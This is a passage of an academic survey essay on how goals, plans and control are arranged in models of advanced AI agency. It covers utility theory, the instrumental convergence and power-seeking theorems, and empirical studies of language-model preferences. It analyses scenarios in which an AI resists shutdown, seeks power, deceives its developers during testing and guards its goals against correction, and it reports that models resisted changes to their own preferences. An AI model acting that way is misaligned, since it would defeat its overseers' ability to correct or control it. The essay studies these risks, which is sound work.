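# Where Goals, Plans and Control Sit in Models of Advanced AI Agency

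## The parts of an agent and the main ways of arranging them

An agent, in the broad sense common in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a system that acts towards some end. A person is the usual example, but cats, companies and countries also qualify. The field has no agreed definition. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of cause and effect, take it to be goal-directedness, meaning that an agent acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's looser approach, a thing is an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it makes its behaviour easier to predict. Formal definitions tend to be too broad. In their literature review, *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) found criteria under which a thermostat or even a soap bubble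 might qualify.

The word "agent" matters because arguments about the dangers of advanced AI often start from it. One example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument that such systems might disempower humanity. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* presents the argument's opening premises as claims that the systems will be agentic and strategically aware, and the later ones as claims about what they would then do. Such a system need not combine wants, knowledge, plans and the means to act in a single body as a human does, though people who try to picture one tend to imagine a very clever human and adjust from there.

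### Four functions, and control

*Decomposing Agency* (2024), a jointly written essay posted by Owen Cotton-Barratt (owencb), divides agency into four functions and illustrates them with making a cup of tea. Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve, in this case getting some tea. Situational awareness is its understanding of the parts of the world that bear on its goals, including where it is, where the kettle is and what making tea involves. Planning capacity is the ability to use that understanding to choose actions that serve the goals, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on. Implementation capacity is the ability to act, which here requires hands and legs.

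A planner can be defined as a function P that takes a description of the situation, s, and a goal, g, and returns a description of an action, a = P(s, g), that serves g at least to some degree. The goal is an input, so the definition doesn't give the planner a goal of its own, and the same planner returns a different action for a different g. People can also plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner with no wish to burgle the house can work out how to do it, and then change the locks. The definition doesn't settle whether engineers can build a strong general planner of this kind. *Decomposing Agency* leaves open the possibility that training for planning ability brings in goals by accident, or that developers secretly add some. The plans would then serve an ulterior motive, as a financial adviser's might when the adviser earns commission.

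People and institutions often divide an agent's functions among themselves. When a doctor runs tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment, the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills, while the doctor supplies the plan and most of the understanding behind it. If the patient is in a coma, the doctor supplies everything except the goal, which still comes from the patient's wishes, as far as they are known. As a legal entity, a listed company has a goal, shareholder value, and can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, but it has no mind to plan with. The board of directors does the planning, under a legal duty to the company's goal, and gets some of its information from employees or an outside recruitment firm.

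Such splits also matter morally. *Divided Agency, Manipulation, and Regret* (2024) discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's theory that one person can decide and another can execute the decision. On that theory, the decider's reasons bear on whether the executor's action is permissible.

Control is a matter of who can stop or change the whole arrangement, which the four functions don't cover. It concerns the people around an agent as much as the agent. A patient at home can stop taking the pills or find another doctor, but a patient in a coma has to rely on relatives, hospital rules and courts. Shareholders can vote directors out, though usually not quickly.

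The parts of an agent cannot always be separated cleanly. A capable agent makes plans to learn more, so what it knows depends partly on what it wants and what it can do. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* inferred that freely mixed parts will work less well than parts that developed together, and pointed to bureaucracies as evidence. Moving context between parts also adds overhead. The boundaries of an agent can be hard to draw too. Money is a form of implementation capacity, but spending it usually means engaging other agents, and it is then unclear whether a hired contractor counts as part of the agent that pays. About a year later, a co-author wrote that the essay asks many more questions than it answers, and valued it mostly as a guard against confused assumptions. That seems fair, since the four functions suggest good questions to ask about a system but are a poor guide to how easily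 anyone could build it from separate parts.

### Language models, prompts and scaffolds

Many current AI agents are built around a language model, which is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train the model to continue text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The input text, called the prompt, may contain a question, a goal, a budget, a rough draft or a description of a character for the model to portray. The model outputs more text, usually choosing each next word partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different answers, most of which are discarded.

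A scaffold is the ordinary software that turns a language model's text into action. In a typical loop, the scaffold puts a written goal and notes on earlier steps into the prompt. The model writes a next step, such as a web search or a piece of code. The scaffold runs that step, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. The four functions of the agent sit in different places. The goal is in the prompt, awareness comes partly from training and partly from the results of earlier steps, planning happens in the network and in the text it produces, and the tools carry out the actions.

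Gardner and Baulin regard the agency of such systems as a facade over pattern completion, and cite critics who deny that the models have any goal-directedness apart from their prompts. This objection concerns what the network is. A program that sends emails and places orders affects the world whether or not the objection holds, and if the critics are right, the goal is in the prompt.

### From one agent to services, agencies and crowds

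The oldest picture of advanced AI is the unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out. It appears in popular fiction and in technical work that treats an AI as a rational agent maximising the expected value of some measure of outcomes. The fear associated with this picture is that a single agent with the wrong goals could have enough power to dominate everyone else, and the proposed remedy has often been an equally dominant agent with the right goals.

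Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began circulating an alternative in December 2016. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls it comprehensive AI services. In this model, general capability is a growing set of systems that each perform some task, including developing new systems, and agents are only one kind of product among them. *Book Review*, a discussion of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle hundreds of languages and their puns but would still be a translation app.

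Drexler also argued that a set of highly capable agents is not itself one large agent. An outsider can consult one system and then ask its competitor the same question, which is impossible with a single agent. He did not think this made services inherently safe. People could assemble a unitary agent out of services, agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally, and bad actors could buy services too.

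In his 2019 report, Drexler expected different kinds of services to run on largely separate systems. Large language models don't fit this expectation, since one network can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he recast the idea as open agency, in which separate systems propose, criticise, carry out and monitor plans, and people choose among the plans. The systems are now separated by role. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and one large model could in principle fill every role. He accepted unitary agents for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game.

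On the persona view, the agent is the character, or persona, that a language model portrays, not the network itself, and the agent's goals are that character's goals. The network has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Drexler accepts this account for models trained only to predict text, but does not find it very reassuring. Such characters have directly threatened people cast as their enemies and, after prompts full of stories about AI against humanity, have talked about conquering the world.

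Unlike open agency, distributed agency doesn't need a designer to assign the roles. The behaviour of a group of interacting agents can have a direction not found in any member, as when trading pushes up a price that no trader set out to raise. Gardner and Baulin suggest that intelligence might arise from interactions in distributed networks. *Agents Without Agency* draws on anthropology and sociology to dispute the long-standing assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual. One version of distributed agency is patchwork AGI, in which many agents that each lack general capability achieve it by coordinating.

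Drexler compared the unitary agent with open agency in terms of goals, plans, actions and control. The table's rows for those two models come from his lists, and the remaining rows apply the same headings to the other models.

| Model | Goals | Plans | Action | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary agent | Inside the agent, by default including a drive for power | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable to people | The agent itself, possibly against opposition | People face a powerful and perhaps deceptive agent |
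| AI services | In the bounded tasks that people commission | In design and planning services that offer options | Task-focused systems, some of them agents | People decide which services to develop, use and upgrade |
| Open agency | In prompts to several different models | In written proposals, which people choose with help from independent evaluators | Task-oriented agents working in small steps | Independent monitors guide the revision of plans |
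| Persona | In the character that the model portrays | In what the model computes and writes in character | Whatever tools the scaffold gives the character | Training and prompts shape which character appears |
| Distributed agency | In many agents and the incentives between them | Partial plans in many places, perhaps no overall plan | Many agents, often with different owners | People can change rules, permissions and channels, but may have no single switch |

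A system can fit more than one row. A persona can act as the critic in an open agency, an open agency can be one trader in a market of agents, and a service whose name suggests a narrow function may contain a unitary agent.

### Description, forecast and proposal

People use each of these models to describe existing systems, to forecast what developers will build, or to propose what they should build, often without saying which. Drexler was more explicit than most. He described AI development as he found it in 2019, with systems that translated languages, steered cars, recognised faces and beat Go masters, and he recommended keeping to that pattern for safety. He thought it fortunate that his recommendation matched existing practice, because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction their field is already taking. Among other forecasts in the same report,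 he predicted that senior decision makers will keep strategic choices for themselves, since an AI system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a co-author of *Decomposing Agency*, treats Drexler's recent writing as a map of what people could build with AI, meant to help them choose better. It warns against reading that writing as a straight prediction of how people will build AI, and doesn't quite treat it as a prescription for how they should.

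We can check a description of a deployed system by finding out where its goal is written down, what it can do without asking and who can switch it off. A forecast depends on whether one large system is cheaper to train and run than several that must keep passing context to each other, and on whether buyers want something that acts without them. Drexler says little about either factor, and the guide's list of questions he doesn't cover in depth begins with the circumstances in which people would want agents even with plenty of powerful non-agentic systems available.

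Even if the forecast of open agency fails and most companies build unitary agents, open agency might still be the safer design. Its supporters would have to show that it catches errors a single agent would have made, and at a price that somebody will pay. Claims about unitary agents also need separate evidence. The unitary model describes a game-playing program well, but that is no evidence that competition will favour unitary agents for everything else. Neither point supports the proposal to build one aligned agent strong enough to suppress all the unaligned ones.

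### A drug and the plant that makes it

To compare the arrangements on a single project, suppose a company wants AI systems to do most of the work of developing a new drug for a kidney disease and building a plant to manufacture it. Drexler lists drug development and factory construction among the tasks suited to an open agency, because they require many skills over a long period and people accountable for each stage.

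In a passage that Drexler quotes, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer and listed some things the instruction fails to rule out, such as stealing resources, multiplying robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler answered by looking at how people divide the work of medical research. Some develop techniques, run experiments or model biological systems. Others allocate money, manage projects or review competing proposals. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures are also involved. The law requires much of this oversight, so an AI system that skipped it would not be doing the job. Engineering design is divided in a similar way. Someone turns a conversation about needs into a technical specification, candidate designs are repeatedly simulated and scored, and only a design that passes screening reaches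 the builders.

If the company gives the project to a unitary agent with one instruction, the agent picks the molecule, books the laboratories and orders the steel, and the company relies on the agent's reports to know what is happening. If it buys AI services instead, it might use one supplier's system to design the molecule and another's to plan the trials, while its own managers coordinate the project. In an open agency, several models draft rival development plans, others look for faults in them, managers pick one, and agents with fixed budgets carry out the next step. On the persona view, the chemist, the engineer and the auditor may be three characters portrayed by one network, so the company has reason to ask how stable each character is. Under distributed agency, the company's agents bargain with those of a trial contractor, a steel supplier and a rival bidder for the same site, and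 they may reach a result that none of the firms chose.

Then, with the plant half built, some patients in the first trial show signs of liver damage. Someone has to stop the dosing within hours and decide, less urgently, what to do about the plant. With a unitary agent, the order to stop goes to the system whose goal it frustrates. In an open agency, the managers can refuse to approve the next step, as long as the monitors reported the damage. When agents from many firms are involved, the company can stop its own, but the supplier's agents will keep delivering steel until someone cancels the contract.

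## Goals inside a single system

People who expect advanced AI to be a dangerous unitary agent usually argue in three steps. They first claim that capable systems will behave as if they were maximising something. They then claim that the same few means, including power over people, will be useful whatever a system maximises. Finally, they claim that developers will find it hard to ensure that a system maximises what they wanted. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the next.

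### Expected utility and the money pump

Decision theory represents a goal by a utility function, u, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so the theory multiplies the utility of each outcome, o, by its probability given the action, a, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

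An expected utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent running the kidney-drug project is one, and it assigns a utility of 1 to a cure, 0.6 to a drug that slows the disease and 0 to failure. A molecule with an even chance of cure or failure has an expected utility of 0.5. A molecule that is certain to slow the disease has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent picks that one.

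The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to maximise expected utility is that other patterns of choice waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, and the agent accepts each time. It ends up with A again but three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. An agent avoids this money pump if its preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If its preferences are also complete, so that it can compare any two outcomes, a utility function can represent its ranking of a finite set of outcomes. Further conditions on how it ranks gambles make it an expected utility maximiser.

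Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, added that any process that optimises a system hard enough will penalise sure losses like these and so remove them, leaving a system that will look like an expected utility maximiser. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is sceptical of this argument, although he assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs.

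One objection is that the conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact history of what a system does over its lifetime and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximiser of twitching, and the victim of the money pump is a perfect maximiser if it enjoys swapping. The victim's trades look like a mistake only because we assume that it cares about A, B, C and its dollars, and not about the trades themselves. Most of our ability to predict behaviour comes from that assumption, which doesn't follow from coherence. To predict that a system will resist shutdown or gather resources, we need to know that it cares about how the world turns out over a long period, which is a claim about its goals.

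In his 2023 essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument. An agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may be unable to rank them, and still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a small bonus. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, so no single utility function represents it. It could lose out by swapping law with the bonus for music, and then music for law without the bonus. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails to show that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

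These objections don't rule out expected utility as a model of some systems, such as game-playing programs. They mean we have to look at a system, or at how its developers trained it, to find out whether the model fits.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, arguing that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent such resistance. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. He argued that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

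The usual candidates are staying in operation, acquiring resources, gathering information, improving one's thinking and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The agent in charge of the drug project would find money and laboratory time useful whether its final goal was healthy patients, a high share price or a long list of publications. The reason to keep one's final goals unchanged is less obvious. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible expects there to be fewer if someone changes it to want none, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

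In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a toy case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Since we know nothing about its goal, we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the best one requires staying on. Staying on is favored because it gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, even if it has no special dislike of being off. The same count works for a fixed set of rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the outcome worth 4 requires staying on.

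The full model has a finite number of states. The agent moves between them by acting, collects a reward R in each state, and discounts later rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best available course of action, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, since power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single outcome, while being on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

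*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two of the paper's theorems that generalise this. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give more power to the first state as to the second. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be the best one. Many decision problems represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so shutdown is the best choice only under a rather particular set of rewards.

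Turner and colleagues then conjectured that agents that care a lot about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The argument about human disempowerment depends much more on this conjecture than on the theorems.

### Tarsney's defence of a core

Tarsney wanted a version that doesn't assume discounted rewards or any particular environment. His agents face decision trees that end in one of a finite set of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and almost never produces an agent that finds every outcome equally good.

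On these assumptions he proves that agents tend to choose situations that give them more power, and that the strength of this tendency depends on how we define "more power". If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

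Survival usually counts as more power in this sense. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it has every lottery it would have had if it were destroyed. Free information also counts as more power, because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the argument fails for these choices. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it can raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants exactly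 one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The two agents prefer different situations, so we can't say which situation is more attractive without knowing something about the agents' goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis has most force if one system gets far ahead of everyone else. Such a system might have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would find that chance tempting, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required very large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for such power and pursuing power is risky.

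He also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. If a group of friends orders a pizza and would accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad's paper is mostly about the gap between a means being useful and an agent taking over the world to get it. He separates three claims. Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom's definition slides from the first claim to the second, and Joe Carlsmith's argument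 about disempowerment depends on the third.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals will often reject a useful means to one goal because it would interfere with the others. A system can also be misaligned without being a concern, for example if it slightly overvalues green tea. To predict a catastrophe, we have to suppose that an AI system gives very little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that it values something else so much that the gain outweighs the disempowerment.

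He objects to the theorems on the grounds that shuffling rewards doesn't tell us how any actual agent got its goals. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more possible criminals, but none of this makes the person more likely to have become a criminal. Upbringing doesn't set a person's values by shuffling them, and training, however imperfect, doesn't set an agent's goals that way either.

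He also shows how easily the count changes. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless inner states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the toy case, ten such states would put the best outcome behind "off" ten times in thirteen. If that is a real prediction, we have an easy way to make AI systems retire. If it is absurd, because any sensible agent would see that the ten states are much the same as one, then counting states was already a poor guide. I find it hard to see how a case that rests on the count alone could avoid this problem.

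Tarsney wrote partly in reply to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper, but the two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tarsney's proofs concern agents with random goals, and he says he hasn't shown that real AI systems will have such goals. He also points out that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training. They assumed that training fixes an agent's rewards in the kinds of situation it has met but leaves them open elsewhere, and showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad's objection still partly applies here, since a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may carry a good deal from familiar situations into new ones.

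The informal argument that AI agents could have badly wrong goals relies on examples from small systems. An agent that earned reward when it saw few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned in training to open chests with keys, then hoarded keys and neglected the chests when keys became plentiful. Thorstad replies that language models understand instructions much better than this. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

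Hardly anyone disputes that a model can tell what people would object to, but this is weak evidence about the model's own goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a system can know what its makers want without wanting it. Developers grow modern AI by adjusting vast numbers of parameters until the behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its goals. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no energy in them. On this view, training likewise leaves behind drives that are only loosely related to what it rewarded, and few such drives would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. The argument doesn't require goals to be random, only that they be loosely linked to training and that the system be powerful enough to get its way. Experiments are needed to find out how loose the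 link is in practice.

### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to find goals of this kind in real models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

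To these choices they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies a little around an average, μ, with a spread, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of averages predicts choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains them.

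The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle of the kind that a money pump exploits, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

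GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. The findings on power were more mixed than the unitary model would predict. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AI systems power without coercion, and this preference did not change with scale. More capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power, though a few still favoured it. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences.

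These findings all concern what models choose when asked directly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, but embedded the question in a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The broad order changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different settings. The models still ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. However, on average across the models, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

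More capable models seemed more sensitive to the setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models. In the school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A headline about what a model values can therefore depend on the kind of document the researchers asked it to write. Trhlik and colleagues didn't establish whether the setting changes the model's preferences or only its guess at what the user expects.

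A more direct test is whether models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models, which could not see the promises, judged which entry was better. Zhou and Ackerman tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

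| First prompt, compared with the second | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| A reward the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, compared with "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the reward, compared with no sponsor | 40.5% |

The preferred rewards made no reliable difference to the models' writing, although the models could clearly have written better. This is strong evidence against reading the fitted utilities as motives. Outcomes did sometimes affect the work, since the models wrote worse when a win would have funded something harmful. That may reflect general training to avoid helping with harm, and developers intend this sort of aversion.

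*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them carry out the ones they picked, so that each choice had a consequence for the model. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short one more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They nearly always preferred abstract questions to the questions that real people ask, and the abstract questions were of the kind that models tend towards when left to write freely.

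Developers have no obvious reason to train a dislike of tedious work into a product they sell for tedious work, so this is some support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training leaves behind preferences nobody asked for. But these preferences concern what the model does next rather than a plan for the world. An agent that merely likes metaphors more than sorting has little reason to acquire resources such as a power station.

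Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models showed fewer cycles when choosing between questions. That trend weakened once they excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. For choices between professional tasks, the remaining trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but a habit of picking the first option is little evidence of how a model's values develop as it becomes more capable.

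### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A unitary agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error of real models has this character. They ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 or 12 at random, equally often, also has a squared error of 4, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence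 is 1.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since overtaken by stronger models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance between them, so the researchers used a matching formula based on the answers' probabilities. For software, they recorded which automated tests each attempted repair passed.

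The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the share was also larger in a model's longer attempts at the same question than in its shorter ones, even though both groups scored about equally well. Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, the share of error from inconsistency stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

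In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of squared error that comes from variance. That share can rise even while a model becomes more reliable in every respect, which affects how much comfort to take from their conclusion. For example, if bias² falls from 70 to 1 and variance from 30 to 9, squared error falls from 100 to 10 and the model's answers scatter less, but error-incoherence triples from 0.3 to 0.9.

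The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training objectives matched them reasonably well. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. These experiments leave out that case, which is the one that worries people about unitary agents. Scattered outcomes also don't rule out a steady aim, since a burglar who tries a different window each night would look inconsistent to someone who recorded only the windows.

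One reason the paper gives for expecting incoherence to last is that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one about rewards. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they have strong commercial reasons to train them for sustained work towards a goal.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but didn't change the bias. An agent can't average over its attempts once it has sent an email or ordered steel, though it can often check its work and correct course. If developers get better at reducing variance in these ways, the remaining error will be mostly bias.

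### One chance to set the goal

If an advanced system is a unitary agent, three failures follow from the model. The agent might seek power, for the reasons already given. It might deceive its developers about goals they would reject, because it is more likely to achieve those goals if they don't find out before it is in a position to act. We would then expect good behaviour in testing from both a safe agent and a patient unsafe one. And because an agent has a reason to preserve its goals, the developers might get only one real chance to set them.

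Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on this last point. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail, but here the tests that matter come only after the system is strong enough to prevent a second attempt. This is a serious argument, and the evidence that current models are inconsistent doesn't refute it, because the argument concerns systems much more capable than the ones in these experiments. But it depends on a fairly sudden change from systems that people can correct to systems that they can't. If the change is gradual, developers will see some of the failures while they can still fix them.

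Under this model, the preferred remedy is to get the system's values right before it has much power. Mazeika and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the population, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match its choices. The trained model's agreement with the majority on choices outside the training set rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias fell. But Zhou and Ackerman found that such choices don't carry over into how hard a model works, so it is unclear how much the training would change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

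Another approach is to have the agent estimate what a particular person wants and act on that. Some systems do this by asking a language model how much the person would pay for various things and fitting a utility function to the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers agree with each other. If a model's answers are that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, its answer for how much would compensate them for swapping the first for the second should be $20. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the judgements, so an agent that maximises the fitted function pursues a goal that the judgements only partly support.

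## Goals supplied by a task, a prompt or a character

An agent that acts on its estimate of what one person wants gets its goal from outside. Several researchers think systems built on language models usually do too, though they disagree about where the goal comes from. Eric Drexler thinks it comes from the task someone sets, while others think it comes from the character the network portrays. Yoshua Bengio would prefer to build systems that have no goals. All of them have to explain what is happening when a system works for days on a hard problem and keeps finding ways around obstacles.

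### Selection for performance

People who first discussed advanced AI had to extrapolate from human thinking because existing systems were so rudimentary. Drexler criticised this habit in a 2018 talk. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces the resulting intuitions to biology, since evolution produced every intelligence we knew before AI. Evolution kept whatever survived and reproduced, so animals have drives to stay alive and get food that persist whatever else they are doing. Developers instead keep the version of a model that performs best on their tasks. A tendency to resist replacement gives a version no advantage unless it also improves performance on those tasks.

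Drexler adds that most tasks are bounded. An agent that orders reactor vessels for the kidney-drug plant has a specification, a budget and a delivery date. Once the vessels arrive, nothing in the task requires more money or a longer life. Instrumental convergence therefore applies less strongly, because an agent's reasons to gain power come from its goal, and this goal is soon complete.

The selection argument removes a reason to assume that AI systems will have survival drives, but it doesn't show that they won't. Long tasks can favour something close to self-preservation, since an agent that lets its process crash or its budget run out will score badly. Models also learn from the writing of people, whom evolution did shape. A task with a clear end can still give an agent reasons to go too far. If the vessels have a 97 per cent chance of arriving on time, the agent could raise it to 98 by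 ordering spares, and a little further by threatening the supplier. The limits on a task therefore have to cover effort and methods as well as the result.

### Characters and the network that portrays them

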